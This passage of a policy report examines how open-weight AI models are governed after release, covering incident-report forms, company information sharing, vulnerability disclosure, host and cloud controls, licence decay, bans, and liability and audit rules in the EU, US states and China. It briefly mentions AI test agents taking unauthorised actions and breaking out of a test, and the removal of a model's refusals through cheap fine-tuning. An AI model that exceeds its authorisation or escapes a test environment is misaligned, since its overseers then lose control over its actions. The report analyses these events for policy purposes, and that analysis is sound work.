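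Countries can adapt the form to their own laws. A government can make more fields compulsory, require some companies to report and invite others to do so, and decide for itself how to respond. If Japan and Kenya kept the same basic fields, they could still combine their reports. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* describes the scheme as non-binding.

The form does not fit open-weight models very well. The name and version of the system are optional, so a report can be complete without identifying the model. A single field covers both the developer and the deployer, although with open weights these organisations often have no contact with each other. None of the 29 fields is for recording whether someone had modified the model or removed its safeguards. If the clinic in the invented example filled in only the compulsory fields, the developer might not learn that the report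 concerned its model.

Governments could fix this by adding three fields: the original model, the exact derivative and the host. At least one public database of AI flaws already separates the developer from the deployer. For a version of Kimi K2, AVID (2026) lists Moonshot as the developer and Together AI as the deployer. The person reporting may not know all of this, so the form should accept "unknown" and let a host or developer add missing details later.

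The source of the reports also matters. Perset and colleagues describe a monitor that finds events in the news, with plans to let people submit reports directly. News stories can reveal a break-in at a famous company, but a monitor that relies on them would have missed what OpenAI's staff saw in May.

### What companies tell one another

Companies can also exchange warnings privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to do so. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information. The first is flaws, such as ways around a model's safeguards or methods of poisoning its training data. The second is threats; the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives likely attackers and technical signs of an attack as examples. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help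 with weapons, hack, or act without human direction. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes the focus as risks to public safety and security, including advanced hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The Frontier Model Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The last three have published the weights of some of their models, so the Forum does include some open-weight developers. But none of the four makes the strongest open-weight models, and the Chinese companies that do are probably not members.

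That gap is serious because the third category could be especially useful to them. The Forum's members, whose closed models are ahead, see many dangerous abilities first. If Anthropic told Z.ai which kind of training had produced a sudden jump in hacking skill, Z.ai could test its next model for a similar jump before publishing the weights. Z.ai could also use the information to make that model better at hacking, which is one reason Anthropic would hesitate to share it. A warning that describes the ability and how to test for it, but leaves out the training method, would carry less of that risk.

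Another group includes many companies that favour open models. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announces a plan to fix and disclose software flaws using open tools, and cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, so it has an interest in promoting them. The founding partners include Hugging Face, JFrog, Mistral and Thinking Machines. Microsoft is also on the list, but the other three Forum members named above are not, and neither are the Chinese companies that lead in open weights. A warning could circulate in both groups without officially reaching Moonshot.

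Some people in China's AI industry are interested in wider sharing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for coordinated incident reporting, so that what one organisation learns can protect others. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which publish strong open-weight models, and from Western groups such as SaferAI. The report does not represent those organisations' views, and endorsing sharing is easier than sending a competitor bad news. Still, it gives the Forum a reason to ask Chinese developers about sharing incident reports.

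### Researchers outside the companies

Many flaws will be found by people who work for neither a developer nor a host. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the company about a flaw privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes. The researcher needs to know that the company won't sue.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers that assurance for its own systems. The company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules, including under American laws against computer intrusion and bypassing technical locks. The promise also covers accidental breaches of the policy. The company waives any terms of service that would prevent disclosure, and if someone else sues, it will take reasonable steps to make it known that it had authorised the work. In return, researchers must minimise harm, take no more data than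 they need and keep the flaw confidential until both sides agree on how to disclose it. The company does not pay rewards.

But the policy covers the company's servers and software, and explicitly excludes safety problems in its models. Researchers can report those to a separate address, but the policy's legal promises don't apply. The policy also generally excludes other companies' services. It therefore wouldn't cover someone who found that a text could hijack the company's Inkling model, or someone who found the flaw while using Inkling through another host.

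Researchers who download the weights and test them on their own computers have less need for such promises of legal protection, because no company's server is involved. But the licence may still restrict some work, and finding out whether a flaw affects real services requires testing those services. Developers could extend the same protection to good-faith research on their models, and hosts could offer it for the models they run. Neither can give permission on the other's behalf, so a shared text adopted by many companies would spare researchers from comparing many separate policies.

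### Reasons to stay silent, and possible remedies

Companies are understandably reluctant to share a full account of a flaw, because it may reveal how they trained a model or arranged their internal systems. OpenAI eventually published a detailed account of its own, but only after five weeks of investigation. Most recipients of a warning need much less detail. A hospital, for example, needs to know which versions are affected and what to switch off, and the developer can tell it that on the first day without revealing anything valuable.

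Competition law is another worry because it limits what rivals can tell each other. Companies that exchange plans could use the exchange to agree on prices or launch dates, and warning a rival about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model necessarily reveals something about a future product. Developers' lawyers also worry about liability, since a victim's lawyer may later use a frank report as evidence. This is especially awkward for open-weight developers, whose reports may admit to a defect in thousands of copies that they cannot fix.

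The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearer rules and protections so that companies have a reason to share responsibly. Its supporters would benefit from those protections, but the request is reasonable if they are narrow. Governments could say that sharing specific safety information does not by itself break competition law, and that a near-miss report cannot be used to punish the company that sent it. They should not excuse the harm itself, because a company could then escape responsibility for an incident by reporting it.

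Near misses may also need to go to a body other than the regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and considers whether reports should go to a regulator, whether people can report anonymously, and how to combine compulsory and voluntary channels. Aviation offers a useful model, since American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. An engineer at an AI company who saw agents break out of a test could use a similar channel, even if a manager thought the matter was closed. Serious incidents should still go directly to a regulator, by whatever deadline the law sets.

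Attackers can also learn from warnings. One remedy is to tell the main hosts and the most active modifiers first, then a few days later tell the public which versions are affected and how to work around the problem, without publishing the working attack. The private stage has to be short, because a group large enough to include most modifiers of a popular model would not keep a secret for long. Attackers could also compare the old weights with the corrected ones to work out what had changed.

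The last obstacle is that nobody has agreed where a warning should go. Hugging Face told its users, the police and the companies whose models had refused to help. OpenAI told Hugging Face, JFrog and the owners of other services one by one. After its own test agents took unauthorised action in 2026, AISI notified GitHub, whose platform the agents had accessed, before publishing an account. These choices were sensible, but each organisation had to work out for itself whom to tell.

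A national contact point could receive incident reports and forward them. AI security institutes have the expertise to do this, but a Chinese developer may not want to share reports with the American one. A channel between Washington and Beijing could carry the most serious warnings, but it would be poorly suited to telling a clinic about a flaw in its email assistant. For ordinary flaws, a public database that gives each flaw a permanent number would work better. Anyone could read it without joining a group, and hosts could automatically check the models they offer against it.

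Such a database would need protection against bad reports. Six days after Frontier's announcement, MacCarthy cited the Kimi K3 test as evidence that open models can misbehave just as closed ones do. His general point may well be right, but the test was weak evidence for it. Publishers should include the exact test settings and give the developer and the maker of the testing software a few days to reply, unless people are in immediate danger. Moonshot might still have declined to comment, but AISI could have explained how to configure the sandbox before the story spread.

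## What model hosts and cloud providers can do after release

People who want to use an open-weight model need somewhere to download it from and a machine to run it on. Many get weights from Hugging Face, or from ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China. Few own enough hardware for the largest models, so most rent machines from a cloud provider or pay a company that already runs the model. These companies still have some control after the developer has lost it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on AI but argues that the firms providing access to models are often best positioned to act.

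Model hosts and cloud providers can restrict only people who need something from them, such as a first download or more computing power, so they have no control over a criminal who already has a copy of the model and enough hardware.

### Controls on downloads and rented machines

A host can gate a model, requiring users to log in, accept the publisher's terms and perhaps wait for approval before downloading it. On Hugging Face, the publisher decides whether to do this. Gating would let the developer warn users, such as the clinic in the earlier example, about a flaw. It does much less to prevent misuse, because anyone who gets access can post the files elsewhere. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, so reposting that model is legal.

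Checking who users are is hard even for a closed service. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use two of its models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A site that offers free downloads usually has even less information about its visitors. Identity checks are more practical for hosts that run models for paying customers, or for a short list of especially dangerous models.

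A host can also remove a model, but this works best before copies spread. In 2023 a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books. By then companies had used it to train models including Claude and LLaMA, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). Removing GLM-5.3 a month after its release would likewise not have undone hundreds of thousands of downloads.

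Removal may be more effective against versions already stripped of safeguards, because most users can't strip a model themselves. It would not stop a group that can pay the $1,200 it costs to strip GLM-5.3.

Cloud providers can watch for suspicious use of rented machines, since they know who is paying, for how many chips and for how long. A $1,200 job is too small to stand out, but the million-dollar training that OpenAI simulated for gpt-oss would be much easier to notice. Monitoring is therefore better suited to catching people who add dangerous skills to a model than people who remove its refusals. Even with a large job, the provider can't tell what the computing is for unless it inspects the customer's data, and customers such as hospitals would have good reason to object to that.

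The Biden administration proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those training certain powerful models. The rules never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues for moving control to the hardware, because weights are files that spread instantly and, like encryption, are harder to control than physical equipment such as centrifuges. It warns that governments could abuse controls built into chips for censorship. To prevent this, several countries would have to approve any use of the controls, with public logs, independent audits and expiry dates. Chips are easier to count than files, but new controls would not cover chips already in use. Small models also keep catching up with large ones, so attackers need fewer chips each year for the same capability.

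### How far use restrictions travel

Some developers forbid harmful uses in a model's licence. An honest person who downloads a third-hand copy can obey that rule only if they know about it. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often people with such copies could obey these rules.

The team collected information on all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found about a million links between models and their derivatives. A program then flagged licences that forbid uses such as surveillance or malware. In a check against 200 licences, 96% of its flags were correct, and it found 91% of the restrictions. The team started from 1,916 restricted models and followed 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away, where a step means changing a model, such as by fine-tuning or compressing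 it, and publishing the result.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps:

*share still showing a restriction ≈ 0.5^(steps / 1.31)*

On that curve, about 59% show one after a single step, 20% after three and under 3% after seven.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could work out from public information which rules applied to a model. This was possible for 38% of models after one step and 9% after seven. The team calls the point where this share falls below 20% the "governance horizon" and puts it at seven steps. This figure understates the problem, because most direct derivatives already fail the test. A model can also pass the test while carrying a permissive label that contradicts a restriction on its parent.

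Software packages seem to preserve licence restrictions better than models do. Xu and colleagues followed Python packages that depend on others with a strict licence, and scored how restrictive their licences were from 0 to 1. The average fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step, but then levelled off at 0.30 to 0.42 instead of heading towards zero. A plausible explanation is that a software package lists its dependencies in a machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model has no such record unless its publisher writes one. The comparison is loose, because the team measured different things for packages and models.

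Hosts could fill in the missing licence information. In the team's simulations, copying a missing label from a model's parent did not move the horizon when hosts fixed fewer than half of the missing cases. Many families of models had no usable label to copy. Requiring publishers to declare their terms worked better, moving the average horizon to 8.5 steps when hosts fixed half the cases and 19.8 when they fixed three-quarters. But the simulation treated a model as restricted if nobody upstream had declared any terms, and a real host that did this would be inventing restrictions no developer had chosen. It would be better for the host to refuse to list a model until its publisher picks a licence.

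More restrictions are lost when people build models into applications. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Where all three had a recognised licence, restrictions designed for AI models carried over in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found 0.4%. Neither figure measures lawbreaking, because an application's licence may cover only its own code while the model's terms still apply to the model. But someone who reads only the application's licence will not learn that the model's terms forbid, say, surveillance. Jewitt and colleagues warn rights holders that adopting a restrictive licence is not the same as enforcing it.

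Many strong models are released without use restrictions. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), which also reports that courts have not tested such restrictions.

### What model cards leave out

A model card is the page that describes a model on a host's site. Hugging Face's template has sections on risks and limitations, but publishers can leave them out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. All but two had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 mentioned an acceptable use policy. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Alibaba had a usage policy for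 Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences referred to it.

Many model cards warn that a model may produce harmful content without explaining what was tested. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would describe the models and synthetic data that shaped a model, the source of its safety training, and its behavior under realistic attempts at misuse. The card for a compressed copy of Kimi K3, for example, would have to name the exact version the copy was made from. A hospital using that copy could then tell whether a warning about the original applied to its copy.

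Chae and colleagues would also write an acceptable use policy into the licence itself. Common licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT grant such broad rights that a separate policy has little legal force, and American courts are often sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. Even the new licence might be hard to enforce. Open-source licences rely on copyright, which may not cover weights because no human wrote them, so Chae and colleagues would extend their licence to other legal rights.

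Developers would still write their own safety cards and would be tempted to leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by the host. They also want hosts to make users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, and to remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to documented misuse.

Hosts may find more dangerous derivatives through labels than one would expect, because people who remove a model's refusals often advertise it to attract users. But if hosts removed every model with such a label, publishers would stop using it. Hosts would then need a way to identify a derivative without relying on its publisher.

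### Tracing a derivative to its source

The easiest way to trace a model is to read what its publisher has written about it. Xu and colleagues' program looked for a parent model in tags, links and file names. On 417 repositories, about 94% of the parent models it reported agreed with GPT-5's judgement, and it found about 94% of those GPT-5 identified. Accuracy fell to about 85% when it also had to name the kind of change made to the parent.

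It did much worse on models with no parent, correctly assigning them none only 69% of the time. GPT-5 may also have made some mistakes, since a second AI model fully agreed with it on only 88% of the repositories rechecked. This accuracy is good enough for studying a million models, but a person should review the evidence before a host deletes someone's work.

Fingerprinting examines the model itself instead of relying on its description. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. Testers can compare two models' weights or their responses to the same prompts. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a related idea to fill in missing records. Fingerprinting is harder when someone has merged several models. Comparing weights fails when a developer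 trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model doesn't inherit the other's weights.

A developer can also sign its files cryptographically, which lets anyone check that a copy is genuine and unaltered. But even a tiny change breaks the signature, so it can't show where a modified model came from. To make that traceable, each modifier would have to sign a new entry in a shared registry and name the parent model. Xu and colleagues favour such registries but describe the technology as "nascent". Honest modifiers would probably cooperate if it were easy, but hosts would still need fingerprinting to trace models from dishonest ones.

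### Whether to ban a dangerous model

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for mandatory safety testing of models from any country. He later added that it should be illegal to offer a model that fails. In his view, attackers would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies would not want it.

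MacCarthy quotes an opposing view from the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that a ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns even though criminals can still get them.

Peng is right about determined attackers. They could use ModelScope or a file-sharing network, so MacCarthy is wrong that they would have to go through an American company. But many would-be attackers aren't that determined or well equipped. A copy of Kimi K3 is of little use to someone without a data centre, and a ban on offering it as a service would leave that person with fewer places to run it. The argument for a ban is much weaker for a model that runs on one machine.

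Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban would actually look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on what the law forbids. An American ban could take several forms:

| What the law forbids | Whom it can reach | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | American developers, before release | Developers abroad |
| Storing them for download | American hosts | Foreign hosts and file-sharing networks |
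| Running the model for others | American clouds and model services | Foreign services, and people with their own machines |
| Possessing or using a copy | Companies and people who obey the law | Anyone willing to hide a copy |

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Downloads are a poor chokepoint. The US rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says open-weight models were exempted because published weights cannot be contained, and notes that the government does not currently enforce the rule even for closed models.

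Hosted access is a better chokepoint, but the legal basis for restricting it is uncertain. The June order to Anthropic treated remote use of a model as an export. Until then, the Commerce Department had consistently held that using cloud software remotely was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If the new interpretation survives, the government might try to apply it to American clouds that run open-weight models for foreign customers, who could then move to a foreign cloud. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. It must have built the model before then, but the order gave it a good selling point.

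A ban would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its own systems. If that model had been banned, the company would have had to give up its copy, but the attackers could have kept one. A ban could affect foreign governments too. In June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, and an American order to remove Qwen from Hugging Face could cut the city off from updates there. In the United States, a ban might also face a free speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system.

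A ban therefore makes most sense when a model is far more dangerous than anything else available, hosts can act within days, and vetted defenders can keep using it. Once attackers can download an equally capable model elsewhere, a ban mostly hurts law-abiding users. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", and that governments should instead choose how each model is released according to its risk. That approach is better where possible, but the US government cannot choose how a Chinese developer releases its models. China's government could, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said in July that it was reportedly considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Chinese developers were still releasing them as of mid-August, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster,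 2026).

### What a common policy would require

Hosts now leave most of these decisions to publishers. Hugging Face provides fields for a model's licence, parent and training data, yet 65% of its models have no recognisable licence tag, according to research that Jewitt and colleagues cite. ModelScope operates under Chinese law, which requires online platforms to verify the identity of people who post on them. That helps trace who uploaded a file, but not everyone who later downloads it. The big American cloud providers forbid customers to use their services for attacks and can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But a customer who rents a bare machine can load almost any model, and the provider may not know which one.

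A common policy would first need a shared way to identify models. Each listing should give the exact model it was built from, what the modifier changed and whether anyone deliberately removed safeguards. When one host removed a dangerous version, it could send the others a digital fingerprint of the files. This would let them find exact copies, and they could use a looser comparison of the weights to flag altered copies for human review.

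Hosts would also have to agree on who decides that a model is dangerous. Alibaba runs ModelScope and makes Qwen, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish models of their own, so if the hosts decided, each would sometimes be judging its own models or a competitor's. Test results from an AI security institute could trigger a review under published criteria, with a quick appeal for the publisher. The institutes would need to keep access to removed models to continue testing them.

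Hosts cannot review every derivative, so they could start with versions of the few strongest models that have been retrained or had their safeguards removed. Enough hosts would have to take part to keep customers from switching to one that doesn't review models. Without liability rules or pressure from large customers, a small host might profit from staying out.

ModelScope's participation would matter most. If Hugging Face removed a model and ModelScope kept it, anyone could still download it within minutes. Chinese and American hosts are unlikely to agree soon on which models to remove, but they could agree on how to label them. Shared labels would take little effort and would not require either side to accept the other's judgement about which models are too dangerous.

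## Who is accountable, and who checks

Taking a model off a website doesn't help people it has already harmed. They need to know whether anyone broke the law and who must compensate them.

In an invented case, a company called Alder publishes the weights of a strong model. A hobbyist called Birch spends $1,200 removing its refusals and posts the result under a new name. A website called Cedar lists Birch's version, and a criminal downloads it and uses it to hack a hospital. The hospital loses $30 million, and two patients suffer lasting injuries because it has to postpone their operations.

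The criminal is plainly guilty, but the police may never find them, and they are unlikely to have $30 million, so the hospital will look to the others involved. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, notes that discussions of open models usually focus on the original developer and often overlook those who adapt and host them. In this case, Birch and Cedar took the last two steps before the crime.

Several laws depend on how much computing a developer used for training. A common estimate is:

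*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens read in training*

If Alder's model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, training took about 3 × 10^25 operations. Suppose also that Alder earns $2 billion a year.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based, and a free download counts as an offer. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts open models from the first two duties if the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share them.

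Under guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued in July 2025, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it restricts use according to the size of the user. Z.ai's special condition for companies with revenue above $10 billion may therefore disqualify GLM-5.3.

A model also loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. Alder's model exceeds the threshold, so Alder must notify the Commission, test the model against attack, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

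A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Its copyright part covers every developer, while its safety part covers only models with systemic risk, a division already present in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the final safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) call for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. Alder's refusals could not withstand a $1,200 fine-tuning job, so to follow the Code, the developer would have to show that the model was acceptable without them.

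Other parts of the Code fit open weights less well. The safety chapter expects ongoing monitoring after release, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes, but Alder cannot see what people do with their copies. The requirement to protect weights from theft is reasonable, since it ends when the developer publishes them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 would give companies more time to meet the separate rules on high-risk systems, but would not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder, 3% would be $60 million, and the hospital would receive none of it. The Commission can also order a recall, but that would only stop Alder from distributing more copies.

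Birch escapes accountability almost entirely. Under the guidelines, a modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. For Alder's model, that threshold is 10^25 operations. At typical rental prices, $1,200 buys very roughly 10^21 operations, about a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The rule makes sense for changes that add a lot of capability, but it doesn't account for changes that remove safeguards. Distributing a hacking tool may still be a crime, but prosecutors would usually have to prove that Birch intended the tool for crime.

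Cedar is not a provider under the AI Act either. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal material it does not know about, as long as it acts once it finds out. It is unclear whether a model without refusals is illegal, so a complaint to Cedar might achieve nothing.

The injured patients may have a better route to compensation than the hospital. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive compensates only people, so the hospital could not use it to recover its $30 million. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. That exclusion probably protects Birch, but Alder is in a weaker position because it sells access to the same model.

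Alder would reply that its model refused to help with crime until Birch changed it. The patients would answer that a model is defective if anyone can remove its refusals for $1,200. Courts have not had a chance to decide, because the directive is only now taking effect. The Commission proposed a law to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### American states

The federal review of new models is voluntary and excludes open-weight models, so the binding American rules on frontier safety come from the states. California's main frontier safety law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and has a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the European one. Alder's model is below that threshold, so SB 53 imposes no duties for it, even though Europe presumes it to be a systemic risk.

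Suppose instead that Alder used 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 would then require it to publish a report about the model when releasing it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Because its revenue exceeds $500 million, it would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not exempt open-weight developers, and it counts letting others copy or modify a model as a form of deployment.

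Even then, Alder would probably not have to report the attack. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on the hospital did neither. A separate provision covers injuries that follow when someone gets or changes a model's weights without authorisation. That would fit stolen weights, but Alder gave its weights away under a licence that let anyone change them.

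New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents faster than California requires, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

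These revenue limits exempt small firms from the heaviest duties. That is reasonable for a university laboratory, but a start-up with $400 million in revenue can publish a model as dangerous as Amazon's. California would still require the start-up to provide the basic report and notice of critical incidents if it passed the computing threshold.

SB 53 makes no exception for foreign companies. Alibaba and Tencent easily exceed its revenue threshold, so whether the law covers them would depend on how much computing they used, which outsiders can usually only estimate. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but would have trouble collecting it from a laboratory with no staff or property in the United States. Birch and Cedar fall outside SB 53 because neither used close to 10^26 operations to train a model.

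The hospital could still sue under ordinary negligence law, since SB 53 provides for penalties, not compensation. Cedar would probably rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post, though it is uncertain whether the law covers a working AI model.

Developers can meet much of what European and Californian law requires with one document. METR (2025), a research group, wrote an example safety framework based on the EU Code, with additions from SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the European term "systemic risk" and says it draws on frontier safety laws in relevant jurisdictions. This gives the EU and California something close to a shared format without a treaty. But an open-weight developer should not copy a framework written for closed models without changes, because it would be promising to monitor users it cannot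 see.

### China

China's main binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. If Alder were Chinese, the rules would cover its chatbot. A criminal's private copy would not be a public service, and the rules contain much less about publishing weights.

The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, gives more specific advice. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. It released the third version of its safety framework on September 14, 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is fairly even-handed about openness. It criticises closed models because one company designs the safeguards, outsiders cannot easily audit them and users cannot adjust them. It also criticises open models, because people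 can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy.

The framework calls for clear responsibilities for developers, service providers and users, and has separate guidelines for developing models, building applications, running them and using them. For open models, according to Tse and colleagues' summary, TC260 asks developers and open-source communities to work together more closely, disclose risks, state which uses they prohibit and make clear who has which security obligations. In the invented case, Alder would warn that its refusals are easy to remove, and Cedar would set rules about what Birch may post.

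None of this is compulsory. In an interview with Chinese state television, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer noted that the framework lists what people must not do when downloading and using open models. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the framework a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. That gives a Chinese company good reason to take it seriously, but not Birch, who may live anywhere. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the previous version, explains that the Cyberspace Administration keeps its influence through these yearly updates.

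Under the intended system of checks, companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the Cyberspace Administration, said in the same article that China still urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards.

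Compensation depends on fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that the provider of a generative AI program is not liable just because harm occurred. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care relative to users when a system acts more autonomously. The hospital would therefore have to show what Alder did wrong. TC260's framework might help the hospital, because a developer could hardly claim that the removal of its safeguards was unforeseeable after a national standards committee had warned about it.

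### Reporting deadlines

The rules that could apply to the attack give different people very different amounts of time.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it and have a model with systemic risk | Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | A death | 10 days |
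| | | Other serious harm, such as to health | 15 days |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Hospitals and other essential services | A significant security incident | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
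| China's 2025 incident rules | Whoever runs the affected network | A relatively serious security incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

A developer's reporting deadline starts when it learns about the incident, which might happen within hours with a closed model. Alder may never learn that its model was involved, so even a one-hour deadline would make no difference. The hospital knows about the attack immediately and has to report it in Europe and China, but it probably doesn't know which model the criminal used.

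Shortening the developers' deadlines further would therefore do little for open-weight models. It would help more if the authority that receives the hospital's report could look for signs of AI use and pass them to Alder and Cedar, which should not have to wait to hear from a voluntary sharing group.

### Who checks the developer's account

Most of these laws rely on companies' own reports, which auditors can check for accuracy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Their definition of a frontier model, one no more than a year behind the best, includes the strongest open-weight models.

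Auditors would examine the whole company, not only the model. They might read training records and minutes of safety decisions, check how the company divides its computing power, and interview staff. Companies worry about trade secrets, so a few of the auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary.

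The proposal defines four levels of assurance, based on how much an audit can prove. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they get more confidential access and also examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet reach the third level or the fourth, at which auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

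An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient with it. Brundage and colleagues propose making auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit jobs and industry, and work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want to find ways to make auditors' pay depend less on the companies they audit. Under their proposal, a separate body would set standards for auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

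That last problem is harder for open-weight models. A developer of closed models can add the cost of an audit to its prices, but Alder gives its weights away. Large cloud companies earn money by running open-weight models, so they could reasonably share the cost of audits.

A government could also assess models itself. Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal to require CAISI testing before release, suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. That count seems too low once Chinese open-weight developers are included. The institute also notes that under the proposal CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A late result would still be useful for a closed model, but it could not stop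 the release of an open-weight model.

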